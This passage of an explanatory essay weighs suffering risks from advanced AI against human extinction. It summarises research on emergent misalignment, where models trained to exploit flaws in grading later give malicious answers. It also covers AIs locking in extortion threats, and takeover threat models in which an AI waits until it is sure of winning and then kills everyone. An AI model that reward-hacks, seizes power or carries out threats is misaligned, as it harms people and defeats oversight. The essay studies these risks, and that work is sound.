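Models can become misaligned even when the training examples show nothing harmful. In another 2025 study on the Center on Long-Term Risk list, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to cheat on small tasks, for example by writing poems that exploited flaws in the grading to score highly. One model, GPT-4.1, then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In a third experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time after being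 trained to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture.

These results are a reason to worry that an AI whose training went wrong might be malicious, and not just have some strange goal unrelated to us, as people have often assumed. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of cruel characters, so a mistake in training might push a model towards one of those. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives this as a reason to study how sadism, spite and a taste for punishment could arise in AI. If an AI is going to be misaligned, the centre would rather it were indifferent to us than malicious.

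But none of these experiments produced an AI with the goal of making people suffer. The models gave alarming answers to questions, which isn't the same as pursuing a goal over months. Their answers were also inconsistent, and some were normal. The experiments used training examples chosen to test for this effect, so we can't use the measured rates to estimate how often it happens in ordinary training.

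Researchers can also partly prevent this by adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour. The model then learns the behaviour as a way of following instructions rather than as part of its character, and the instruction is left out when people use the model. This greatly reduces the bad behaviour, but Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues found in 2026 that similar instructions could still bring it back. A modified version of the method reduced this problem.

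### Threats

Threats can cause suffering that nobody wants for its own sake. Suppose one AI cares about preventing suffering and controls a galaxy that another AI wants. The second AI threatens to create a trillion minds in agony unless it gets the galaxy. If the first AI gives in, nobody suffers. If it refuses, carrying out the threat would only waste resources, so the second AI will probably back down.

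The second AI can avoid this problem by making it impossible to back down. It might build an agent that must carry out the threat if the first AI refuses, and let the first AI inspect the agent's program. But the first AI may already have made itself unable to give in to threats. Then a trillion minds suffer, although both AIs would have preferred almost any other outcome.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example of how this could happen by accident. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can bind its successor to demand 60 per cent of it. If checking what the other has done takes time, both may commit before either finds out. The demands then add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can lower its own. DiGiovanni works for the Center on Long-Term Risk, where conflicts of this kind are one of the two main subjects.

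A surrogate goal can make such conflicts less harmful. Before any bargaining starts, the AI that aims to prevent suffering builds a successor that also aims, with slightly higher priority, to prevent something harmless, such as the destruction of certain blue tiles. An extortionist will then threaten the tiles. The successor gives up as much to protect them as it would have given up to prevent suffering, so the extortionist loses nothing by the change. If the bargaining fails, the extortionist destroys the tiles instead of causing suffering.

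The tiles serve the same purpose as the paper in Yudkowsky's patch, and they may have the same flaw. An AI could notice that others threatened the tiles only because it cared about them, and might then want to remove that goal. Trust is another problem, because an AI with less to fear from a failed negotiation might demand more, and others would then refuse to cooperate with it.

In DiGiovanni's other main example, two AIs agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and abide by the result. That would be much better than a real war, provided the simulated soldiers couldn't feel anything.

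Threats could cause extreme suffering only if there are at least two powerful agents, because an AI that already controls everything has nobody to extort. One side must care about suffering, the other must be able to create it, and at least some threats must fail and be carried out. The last condition is the least likely to hold. Both sides lose when a threat is carried out, so very capable AIs would have strong reasons to avoid that. DiGiovanni concedes that AIs will probably use safeguards like surrogate goals without outside help.

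He worries that someone might rule out the safeguards too early. A company might sensibly forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The centre plans to test whether current models recommend hasty commitments of this kind, and to ask AI companies to keep the option open.

A spiteful AI would be more dangerous because it would gain something from carrying out a threat. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that training could produce spite by accident if it rewards AIs for doing better than others. In a game where one player's loss is always the other's gain, hurting an opponent is as good as helping oneself, and an AI might keep acting this way in situations where it makes no sense. The Center on Long-Term Risk had been testing whether this happens but had not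 published the results as of its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

Developers could reduce the risk with little effort by not selecting AIs for how well they do relative to others. But an AI without any spite might be easier to exploit, which would matter if it was the one that shared our values.

### Cruel people with powerful AI

In the other routes, suffering is an accident or a tool. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are concerned with people who might want it. They use "malevolent" for people who score very high on at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

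- **Machiavellianism**, or manipulating others for one's own benefit.
- **Narcissism**, an inflated sense of one's own importance.
- **Psychopathy**, which combines callousness with impulsiveness and a lack of guilt.
- **Sadism**, taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Such people often rise to power, perhaps because several of these traits are linked to wanting power and may help people get it. Althaus and Baumann give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire. According to his minister Albert Speer, he had a film of their deaths "shown over and over again".

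Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had had an obedient AI and a way to live forever as a copied mind. Nobody would have been left to restrain them, and they could have gone on making new victims.

Advanced AI could also lead to extreme suffering without a cruel dictator. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI whose makers tell it to give everyone alive their own planet or galaxy, with no rules about what they do there. If only one person in a million used their galaxy for torture, there would be torture in about 8,000 galaxies. Less deliberate cruelty could also be common. Players of computer games already kill thousands of characters for fun, and future developers might give characters feelings to make them more convincing.

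To cause extreme suffering with AI, a sadist has to get and keep control of the most powerful AI, and the AI has to obey. An AI that ignored its instructions might kill everyone, including the sadist, instead of carrying out the plan. Unlike a near miss, malice therefore becomes more likely as researchers get better at making AI do what its owner wants.

The last step is probably the least likely, because the ruler has to want suffering on an enormous scale and keep wanting it. A ruler with AI servants would have less practical use for brutality than past tyrants did. Few people enjoy watching torture, and some of those who do might lose interest. But such a ruler wouldn't need anyone else to want the suffering.

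It is also uncertain how much a leader's personality matters. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that political instability and extreme ideologies may explain the great atrocities better than personality does, and that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. But they argue that personality can make a substantial difference in a dictatorship, since some people who rose to power in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, governed fairly well. They call the evidence for some of the wider effects of malevolent leaders, such as a greater risk of war, "fairly weak".

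Such people are hard to keep out of power because the most dangerous ones are good at hiding their dark traits. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths who were caught and imprisoned. They usually measure these traits with interviews and questionnaires, in which an intelligent person can lie. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that people can't cheat, perhaps including reports from former colleagues.

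### How likely is this compared with extinction?

The main reason to think extreme suffering is much less likely than extinction is Yudkowsky's argument that most simple goals would lead an AI to kill us rather than make us suffer. For nearly any goal, humans are either in the way or made of useful atoms, and very few goals require people to be alive and in pain.

This is a good argument about goals that have nothing to do with people. But developers are aiming for human values, so if they fail, the AI's goals are more likely to be close to those values than unrelated to them. Emergent misalignment is some evidence that training can err toward human cruelty. Even so, suffering is only one of many things an AI with nearly human values could get wrong.

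Threats are another way around the narrow-target argument. An extortionist can infer what its victim fears most from the victim's values, and can threaten to bring it about without caring about suffering itself. An AI that wanted only paperclips could threaten to torture people if it thought this would get it more paperclips.

The best answer to why an AI would cause extreme suffering is probably that it could do so as a by-product of pursuing another goal. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could cause suffering if its workers could feel pain. This could also happen after the AI had killed all humans, so it is a mistake to treat human extinction and an s-risk as mutually exclusive when estimating their probabilities.

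If an indifferent AI could create suffering minds as by-products, it could also create happy ones, and without knowing more about digital minds it is hard to say which would be more common. How much the happy minds could make up for the suffering ones is a separate question about values.

The prospects are better if people or other beings with some kindness keep control. Sotala and Gloor mention an argument by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, that advanced civilisations might devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure or as much pain as possible. If producing either took the same resources, even a slight preference for pleasure could lead to more happiness than suffering overall. The argument doesn't apply if one uncaring AI controls everything, and a future with more happiness than suffering could still include a vast amount of torture.

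They also discuss the suggestion that people are "not evil, just lazy". We factory-farm animals because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Cheap technology could therefore end some suffering without anyone becoming kinder. But technology could just as well make cruel practices cheaper, as it did with factory farming.

Published estimates don't settle how likely s-risks are. Sotala and Gloor describe them as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, but give no figures. Daniel rated s-risks as more probable than the Center on Long-Term Risk did in a later guide, but the Center was judging only the worst s-risks, so the two ratings don't necessarily conflict. In its research agenda on malicious AI, the Center adds that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely.

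These are opinions from a small group of people, most of whom have worked for the same organisation, and there is no record of past cases to check them against. The overall probability also depends heavily on the chance given to each step. If a route has four steps, someone who gives each an even chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets about 6 per cent for the whole route. Someone who gives each a one-in-ten chance gets 0.01 per cent, which is over 600 times lower. For a step such as "computer programs can suffer", nobody can show that an even chance or a one-in-ten chance is unreasonable.

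Extreme suffering is more likely if several routes lead to it, since any one of them is enough. Four independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give almost a 4 per cent chance of at least one. But the routes aren't fully independent. If programs can't suffer, suffering as a by-product becomes very unlikely, and threats and cruelty could affect only people and animals, which excludes most of the possible victims.

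The narrow-target argument makes it reasonable to think that an AI that escaped control would be far more likely to kill people than to torture them. It is much less reassuring about what the AI would create afterwards, because the risk of suffering then depends mostly on whether the AI's workers could feel pain.

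## The argument that a fast death is the least bad outcome of losing control

Some people are almost comforted by the idea that an AI that escapes control is far more likely to kill people than to torture them. One of them, in the LessWrong forum post *How likely is AGI to force us all to be happy forever*, isn't much bothered that AGI might kill us all, because "dying happens to people all the time". The writer is more afraid of an AGI that controls people's minds and never lets them die.

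The reasoning behind this attitude goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans lose control of the world to AI systems and can't get it back.
2. After that, either everyone dies quickly, everyone dies slowly, or people survive on the AI's terms.
3. Surviving on the AI's terms is worse than dying quickly.
4. So a quick death is the best outcome left.

A slow death could be better than a quick one if it left people many good years, so the argument works only if "slow" means years of misery. With that assumption added, the conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises may still be false.

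### Quick death compared with a good outcome, and with keeping control

Even if the argument works, it doesn't follow that a quick death would be good. Someone on the third floor of a burning building may have no better option than to jump and break both legs, but the broken legs are still bad. Quick extinction would cut billions of lives short.

The argument also assumes that control has already been lost, so it doesn't show that a quick death is better than keeping control. To rank extinction above human control, it would have to be shown that a future run by humans would be worse than nothing. That claim isn't absurd. Magnus Vinding argues in *Thoughts on AI pause* that human control carries more than a negligible risk of the worst outcomes, and that it is unclear whether keeping or losing control is worse for s-risks.

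Suppose a good future under human control is worth 100, a terrible one is worth −1,000 and quick extinction is worth 0. If human control has a 5 per cent chance of leading to the terrible future, its expected value is 95 minus 50, or 45. If the chance is 10 per cent, its expected value is 90 minus 100, or −10. Someone who believed the 10 per cent figure would rank quick extinction above human control, but the argument doesn't include the evidence about how humans would use their power that they would need to support that figure.

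Someone who thinks a fast death is the least bad outcome of losing control would still have little reason to welcome an AI takeover, because the AI might do something other than kill them quickly.

### Why an AI might kill everyone

Most people who expect a takeover to kill everyone don't expect the AI to hate us. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI indifferent to people would still have good reasons to kill them.

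One reason an indifferent AI might kill people is that they, like all living things, contain energy and materials it could use. It might also surround the sun with solar collectors, which would leave the Earth to freeze. The sun has far more energy than everything alive on Earth, but Soares points out that the AI could take both.

People are also potential rivals because, even if they are no match for a superintelligence themselves, they have built one and could build another. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch everyone forever. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

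Soares argues against the hope that humans could survive by being useful to AI. He notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are there because some people like them. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to his and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

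*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the EA Forum, presents a more hopeful view. It argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other, and that none of these outcomes is a catastrophe. That may be true while both sides have power. After a takeover humans have none, and being ignored is then dangerous, as it is for earthworms when people build a road.

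Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepted some of this but thought Soares was far too confident. He replied under Soares's post that the chance a takeover would kill billions of people was about 50 per cent rather than 99. By his estimate, killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would happily spend more than that on treating fictional characters well. Even a faint preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would therefore matter more than the resources.

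Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was war between AIs. An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but an AI with a powerful enemy could lose a war by waiting, so it might not stop to protect people. He also worried about weaker AIs that couldn't make people harmless without killing them. He thought both were more likely than an AI killing us for our atoms because it didn't care about us at all.

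These routes differ in how quickly people would die. Yudkowsky has described an AI that waits until it is almost certain to win and then kills everyone within the same second, so that nobody can respond. But a weaker AI might use a pandemic or a nuclear war, which would leave many people to die slowly of hunger or radiation sickness. A war between AIs could be just as slow. So a quick death might be unlikely, even if it would be the least bad outcome.

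### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He guesses that there is about a 25 per cent chance that everyone would die, and that on average about half of the people now alive would die. He warns that the notes are "pretty low-effort" and that the subject is very speculative.

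He considers three ways in which a takeover could kill people:

| Cause of death | Deaths short of extinction | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's industry makes the Earth unliveable | About a 25% chance that a large share of people die (including extinction) | About 15% |
| Killing people helps the AI take or keep power | About 25% of people die on average | About 5% |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | About an 8% chance of many deaths (including extinction) | About 4% |

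Greenblatt's chances of extinction in a takeover add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of takeovers, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average death toll across all takeovers is about half of humanity. Treating the outcome as either extinction or survival is therefore too simple, because in many of the takeovers he imagines, billions of people die and billions live.

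Most of the risk of extinction comes from industry. An AI that built factories and power stations as fast as it could might boil the oceans. To keep people alive, it would have to move them into shelters first, which Greenblatt thinks would probably delay it by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough for it to do so.

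Greenblatt puts the chance of such a wish at about 85 per cent, and the chance that it would be enough at about 80 per cent, so people would survive the industry for this reason in roughly 70 per cent of takeovers. The wish might not be enough if the AI was too impatient to accept any delay, or was racing other AIs. The AI might also never build the shelters, since people and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities. But he gives a 30 per cent chance that the AI would care about human survival much more than slightly, which would probably overcome these problems.

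The AI might slightly want to keep people alive because of its training or because it hopes to trade. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans. It might also hope that if it kept people alive, other powerful beings, which it could predict but never contact, would do something it wanted in return. When a reader asked how much of his estimate depended on these kinds of trade, Greenblatt said maybe 60 per cent but that he didn't know. The same reader thought an AI that kept people for trade might put them in storage rather than let them live their lives.

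We can't tell from his figures how often a takeover would end in a *quick* death. He counts anything that kills everyone within 300 years as extinction, which includes very slow deaths. He also counts some changes to living people as deaths, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. He adds in a footnote that people might suffer other fates as bad as death or worse, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

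The figures also vary over time and between people. In a comment on Soares's post two years earlier, Greenblatt had put the chance of extinction at about a third, and he later lowered it. One reader of the 2025 notes followed the same reasoning but gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care about people even a little.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a takeover to kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone. If the oceans began to heat up, people would fight back, and the AI would either lose or wipe them out. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill about half the passengers. Given a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. But a conflict, unlike a plane crash, can stop partway if one side surrenders. Most human wars end long before one side has killed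 everyone on the other, and an AI might also stop once people could no longer threaten it.

### Soares on slight preferences

A billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy. An AI might like having people around but like an extra galaxy more, just as someone who likes apples but prefers peaches may never buy an apple. Greenblatt means a different kind of caring, one that respects what existing creatures want. He doubts that humans would do anything as bad as killing aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, just to use the planet for something better.

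Another reader replied with a less flattering example, a planet of conscious beings who believe the best possible future is for all of them, including their children, to be turned into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force out of care for them, and the beings would see this as a disaster.

In his reply to Greenblatt, Soares similarly objected that an AI's weak preferences about humans, if it had any, would probably become distorted, and that existing people probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy those preferences. If existing people were the best way, he added, the result would probably be bad.

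To see what he might mean, suppose an AI learned in training to value human approval. It might get more approval from billions of simple simulated people who said "amazing work" all day than from real people, who complain. It would then have no use for real people, and its interest in humans wouldn't save them. If it did keep them, it might alter them until they approved of everything, which is a life few people would choose.

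If Soares's objection is right, survival is less likely and also looks worse. This is a problem for anyone who takes comfort in the idea that an AI might care about us slightly, because its reason for keeping us alive would also affect how it treated us. An AI that respected people's wishes would probably give them tolerable lives, while one that sold people to aliens would treat them however the buyers wanted.

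Distorted preferences needn't lead to agony, though. People are fond of dogs, and their taste for flat faces has produced pugs that struggle to breathe. But most pet dogs, including many pugs, seem to have lives worth living. An AI with odd tastes in humans might likewise harm us in some ways but leave us with lives worth living.

In the discussion under his 2023 post, Soares wrote that humanity might survive with a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo. He hadn't thought much about which was more likely, because he cared far more about losing the rest of the universe. That is a sensible priority for someone trying to prevent a takeover, but it doesn't settle whether life in the zoo would be worse than death.

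### The AIs that would keep us alive

Yudkowsky argues that, of all the AIs that might take over, only a small share would give people a fate worse than death. But whether surviving would be better than dying depends only on the AIs that would keep people alive, and a larger share of those may give people such a fate.

Suppose that of 1,000 possible AIs, 900 would kill everyone, 95 would keep people in tolerable conditions and 5 would torment them. Only 1 in 200 of all the AIs would torment people, but 1 in 20 of those that kept people alive would. *Worse than an unaligned AGI*, another LessWrong post, makes the related point that an AI keeping humans alive to torture them would be a sign that we had come closer to aligning it than if it had used them for their atoms.

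The share would be even higher if most of the AIs that cared about people were near misses, and lower if many of them simply left people alone. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* is more optimistic. They more or less expect relative disempowerment, with humans living well on less than 1 per cent of the world's income, and find that acceptable. They think a future of poverty and oppression would be much worse but is less likely.

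If the commenter is even partly right, only some of the ways of surviving on the AI's terms would be worse than death. We then have to ask how likely each one is and how good or bad it would be.

### The one-in-six threshold

Suppose a quick death is worth 0, a tolerable survival is worth +10 and a terrible survival is worth −50. The numbers are invented, and each is for the future of humanity as a whole. If *p* is the chance that survival turns out to be terrible, the expected value of surviving is:

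10 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* = 10 − 60*p*

Surviving is better than a quick death, which is worth 0, only if *p*, the chance of a terrible survival, is less than 10/60, or 1 in 6. If *p* is 1 in 10, surviving has an expected value of +4. If *p* is 1 in 4, its expected value is −5, and a quick death is better.

The threshold depends on how bad the terrible case is compared with how good the tolerable case is. It equals the value of tolerable survival divided by the difference in value between the two cases, which is 60 in this example.

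| Tolerable survival | Terrible survival | Surviving is the better gamble if the chance of the terrible case is below |
|---|---|---|
| +50 | −50 | 1 in 2 |
| +10 | −50 | 1 in 6 |
| +2 | −50 | 1 in 26 |
| +10 | −1,000 | 1 in 101 |

Someone who thinks captivity is barely worth living through might use the third row, while someone who thinks endless torture is a hundred times as bad as tolerable captivity is good would use the last. Two people who agree completely about what an AI would do could still disagree about whether they would want to survive it.

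The threshold applies to the chance of the terrible case *if people survive*, which is higher than its chance across all takeovers. On Greenblatt's figures, people survive in about 75 per cent of takeovers, so a quick death would be the better outcome only if the terrible case occurred in more than 12.5 per cent of all takeovers (a sixth of 75). This figure falls as survival becomes less likely. For someone who thinks people would survive in only 10 per cent of takeovers, it is about 1.7 per cent.

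Deaths during the takeover can also change the threshold. Suppose 35 per cent of people die in the tolerable case, which lowers its value from 10 to 6.5, but everyone survives in the terrible case. The threshold then falls to about 1 in 9. If 35 per cent die in both cases, the value of the terrible case rises from −50 to −32.5, and the threshold stays at 1 in 6.

Setting a quick death at 0 assumes that nothing good or bad comes after it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is roughly right. In *Losing the Future*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that superintelligent AIs won't need consciousness, just as the chess computer Deep Blue played well without it, but they stress that this is only a guess.

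If they are wrong, the AI's workers might suffer on an enormous scale, whether or not the AI spared any humans. Suppose their suffering is worth −30. A quick death for humans is then worth −30, tolerable survival −20 and terrible survival −80. Each value is 30 lower than before, so the gaps between them are the same and the threshold is still 1 in 6. The workers' possible suffering is a strong reason to fear a takeover, but it doesn't make a quick death any better compared with survival.

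### Whether people could leave

The LessWrong writer who feared an endless life noted that people usually stop others from killing themselves, sometimes by putting them in a mental hospital. The writer's concern was that an AI that learned this from us might regard any wish for a finite life as something to prevent.

If captives were free to die, those who found life unbearable could escape it, so the terrible case might be worth −1 instead of −50. That would raise the threshold from 1 in 6 to 10 in 11, so surviving could be the better gamble even if it would probably go badly. That freedom wouldn't protect everyone, since small children couldn't make the choice and captives with false hopes of release might never make it.

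People also disagree about which futures would be worse than death. Greenblatt doesn't count it as death if an AI copies someone's mind into a computer and that person is happy with the change on reflection. One reader suggested that many religious people would rather die than have an AI copy their minds and trade them to aliens for a zoo. If so, they would consider some of the futures that Greenblatt counts as survival worse than death.

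### Three versions of the conclusion

*Varieties of doom* argues that the word "doom" covers a range of outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse, and that people who stop believing in one start worrying about another. The claim that a quick death is the least bad outcome is similarly ambiguous, with at least three possible meanings.

The weakest version of the argument is that *some* ways of surviving would be worse than a quick death. On almost any view, a future in which an AI tortured everyone forever would be worse. Greenblatt and Soares disagree about how likely people are to survive a takeover, but both could accept this claim.

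The numbered argument depends on the strongest version of this claim, that a quick death is better than *every* way of surviving. One counterexample is enough to refute it. If an AI kept people healthy, left them free to die and otherwise ignored them, most of them would probably be glad to be alive.

The intermediate version of the argument, that a quick death is better *on average* than survival, could be true. Nobody has a good estimate of how often an AI that kept people alive would torment them. The reasons for thinking that only a narrow range of AI goals would lead to torment suggest that it would be uncommon even among these AIs, so someone who values a terrible survival at −50 could reasonably choose to survive. Someone who values it at −1,000 would need to be about 99 per cent sure that survival would be tolerable, and nobody knows enough about future AI to be that sure.

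## How much suffering weighs against lost good

Comparing quick extinction with an s-risk requires weighing the happiness that extinction would prevent against the suffering that the s-risk would add. If one person values a terrible survival at −50 and another at −1,000, they may disagree only about how heavily to weigh suffering against happiness.

Philosophers have given four main kinds of answer. The table applies them to three futures, using invented numbers. The good future contains 100 units of happiness, the terrible one contains 100 units of equally intense agony, and the mixed one contains 99 units of happiness and 1 of agony. Extinction contains neither and is worth 0.

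| View | Good future | Terrible future | Mixed future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric: equal intensities cancel | 100 | −100 | 98 |
| Weighted: suffering counts ten times over | 100 | −1,000 | 89 |
| Threshold: no happiness makes up for agony | 100 | Below 0, whatever happiness is added | Below 0 |
| Negative utilitarianism: only suffering counts | 0 | −100 | −1 |

On the symmetric view, extinction is halfway between the good future and the terrible one. On the weighted view, going from extinction to the terrible future is ten times as bad as going from the good future to extinction. For a negative utilitarian, a painless extinction loses nothing that matters, so it is as good as the good future and better than the other two.

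### Equal weight and extra weight

The best argument for symmetry is that it respects the way people weigh their own experiences. If a woman judges that an hour of dancing exactly makes up for an hour of toothache, it is hard to see why anyone else should count the toothache double. The view requires pleasure and pain to lie on a single scale. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen defends this in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, where he treats them as opposites on that scale.

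Symmetry is much harder to accept when one person suffers and others benefit. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding points out that symmetry would make it right to torture some beings if others got enough pleasure from it. Defenders of symmetry usually reply that nobody should do this in practice, or that the case is unrealistic. Vinding answers that symmetry still implies the torture would be right, and that we make a similar trade whenever we create new happy beings with resources that could have prevented extreme suffering.

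Weighted views start from the idea that relieving suffering is more urgent than adding happiness. Karl Popper, as quoted in *Compassionate Principlism*, wrote that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", and that there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. Most people would comfort a crying child before entertaining a cheerful one. A weighted view can explain this and still count the cheerful child's fun as good.

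Giving suffering extra weight can override people's judgement of their own lives. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, a man with twice as much happiness as suffering has a life worse than none, even if he is glad to be alive. Defenders of the extra weight could apply it only when one person suffers for another's happiness, and let people judge their own lives. That would respect the man's judgement, but enough pleasure for others would still justify torturing someone, because any fixed weight only raises the amount required.

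### Suffering that nothing makes up for

On threshold views, happiness can make up for ordinary suffering, but no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond a certain severity. Some people find support for this in Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. A few citizens leave when they learn of it, and many readers sympathise with them.

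Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that the story supports a threshold, because he thinks readers object to the way the city uses the child. He imagines instead a child in a far-off country whose misery does nothing for the city, but whose rescue would destroy it. The city's happiness then no longer seems to him too little to justify leaving her there.

He gives a better argument for a threshold, though he doesn't endorse the conclusion. It rests on two claims that many people find plausible:

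- Some number of lives of unbroken agony, perhaps ten billion, is worse than *any* number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many good lives there are, enough lives that are not worth living would outweigh them, even if those lives are only just below zero.

The first claim implies that even one life of agony is worse than any number of mildly bad lives. If one were no worse than a million mildly bad lives, ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than ten billion times a million mildly bad ones, which the claim rules out. By the second claim, any population of good lives would be outweighed by enough mildly bad lives. One life of agony is worse than all those mildly bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too. A future with a single life of agony is therefore worse than an empty one, however many happy people it contains.

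The proof assumes that any two populations are comparable. It also assumes that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Finally, it assumes that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. Giving up the first assumption helps very little, because it would still follow that wiping out all sentient life is *no worse* than a wonderful future with enough terrible lives in it. Mogensen suggests that "enough" might be ten billion, and cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. If each of them had a one in 10¹⁸ chance of a terrible life, the expected number of terrible lives would be ten billion.

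Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject one of the two claims. Someone who rejects the first can hold that ten billion people in agony are better than a vast enough number of people whose lives are slightly bad. Someone who rejects the second can hold that the best human lives contain something, such as autonomy or meaning, that no number of slightly bad lives outweighs. Both positions are uncomfortable, but so is the view that one tortured person makes a galaxy of happy people worse than nothing.

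The main objection to thresholds uses a series of small steps. Ten people suffering pain at 99 on some scale seems worse than one person suffering the worst possible pain, at 100, because the pain is barely milder and ten times as many people have it. A hundred people at 98 seems worse again. After 99 steps, there are 10⁹⁹ people with a faint headache that scores 1. If every step made things worse, those headaches are together worse than the one person's agony. Anyone who holds a threshold view therefore has to reject one of the steps. They have to say that at some point, perhaps between 71 and 70, one person's pain is worse than *any* number of people suffering very slightly less.

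One reply puts the threshold at the point where a sufferer would no longer agree to go on in return for anything later. That makes the line less arbitrary, because the sufferer's attitude changes there, though two people in almost the same pain could be on opposite sides of it. Others, including the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have questioned whether "worse than" carries over from step to step, but Mogensen says he can't take that idea seriously. The objection also relies on judgements about 10⁹⁹ people, a number nobody can picture, so a defender of thresholds can reasonably trust the judgement about torture more.

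Risk raises a further problem for this view. If any chance of unbearable suffering outweighs all the happiness at stake, we should never do anything enjoyable. If we instead ignore chances below one in a million, we can accept an act with a one in two million chance of causing such suffering, but a million acts like that together carry a chance of about 39 per cent.

### Giving happiness no weight

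Negative utilitarianism avoids the series of small steps because it needs no threshold. In the version Knutsson (2017) discusses in a paper on the world destruction argument, an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in less total suffering. Happiness matters only as a means to reducing suffering, for example when cheerful people are kinder to others.

Simon Knutsson, who finds the view appealing, argues that there is nothing positive to count. When he examines his own experiences, he can't find any above neutral, and even his major accomplishments brought mainly relief. He thinks we call a day at a spa pleasant because it has fewer discomforts than other days. If he is right, an empty universe lacks nothing, because nobody in it needs relief.

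The implication negative utilitarians still find hardest to defend is that a single headache makes a paradise worse than nothing. Knutsson's account of pleasure also has the odd implication that a perfect day could be no better for a person than a day under a perfect anaesthetic. Yet most people would refuse the anaesthetic on the best day of their lives, and not only because someone might miss them. Knutsson replies that people who report positive experiences may be labelling them differently, and admits that he is unsure what more anyone can say.

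### Is the worst pain more intense than the greatest joy?

Some of this disagreement may be about facts instead of values. If the worst pain is a hundred times as intense as the greatest joy, someone who gives equal weight to pain and joy of the same intensity will still want a hundred hours of the greatest joy to make up for one hour of the worst pain. Someone who thinks the two are equally intense, but gives suffering a hundred times as much weight, will want the same.

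In humans, pain seems to reach greater extremes than pleasure. Brian Tomasik notes in Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* that most of us would not endure torture in exchange for any joyful event of the same length. Carl Shulman has an evolutionary explanation. An animal can lose all its future offspring in one moment by dying, but the best single event can bring it only a chance of one pregnancy or some extra status. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain from injury more strongly than intense pleasure from sex.

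Engineered minds needn't share our evolutionary history. In 2012 Shulman considered hardware built to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and other hardware built to do the same for pain. By symmetry, he expected the two to be equally efficient. If so, our worst pains outweigh our greatest pleasures only because of how we evolved, and future minds could have joys as great as our worst agonies.

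In a separate reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares the question to asking whether a joule of energy can produce more fear or more pride. He adds that efficiency is different from intensity. The most efficient pleasure machine might produce a trillion faint pleasures and no overwhelming ones. Pleasure and pain hardware could therefore be equally efficient even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure. Pain hardware might also be easier to build.

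Vinding accepts much of the evolutionary explanation but thinks it proves little about value, since equal intensity wouldn't make pleasure and pain morally equal. He adds that most of us have been as far from the worst possible suffering as from the greatest possible bliss, so our limited experience could make us underestimate either. And if intense pain helped animals to compete, it might also help artificial minds in a competitive future. He cites people who have known extraordinary bliss and still don't think it matters as much as suffering, but they are only a handful, and it is easy to find others who would disagree.

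The evolutionary explanation weakens a view more when the view rests mostly on intuition. In *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, Tomasik says his strongest motivation for focusing on suffering is the feeling that extreme suffering is horrible in a way that no positive good can match. A creature whose pains were more intense than its pleasures would probably have that feeling whether or not it was correct.

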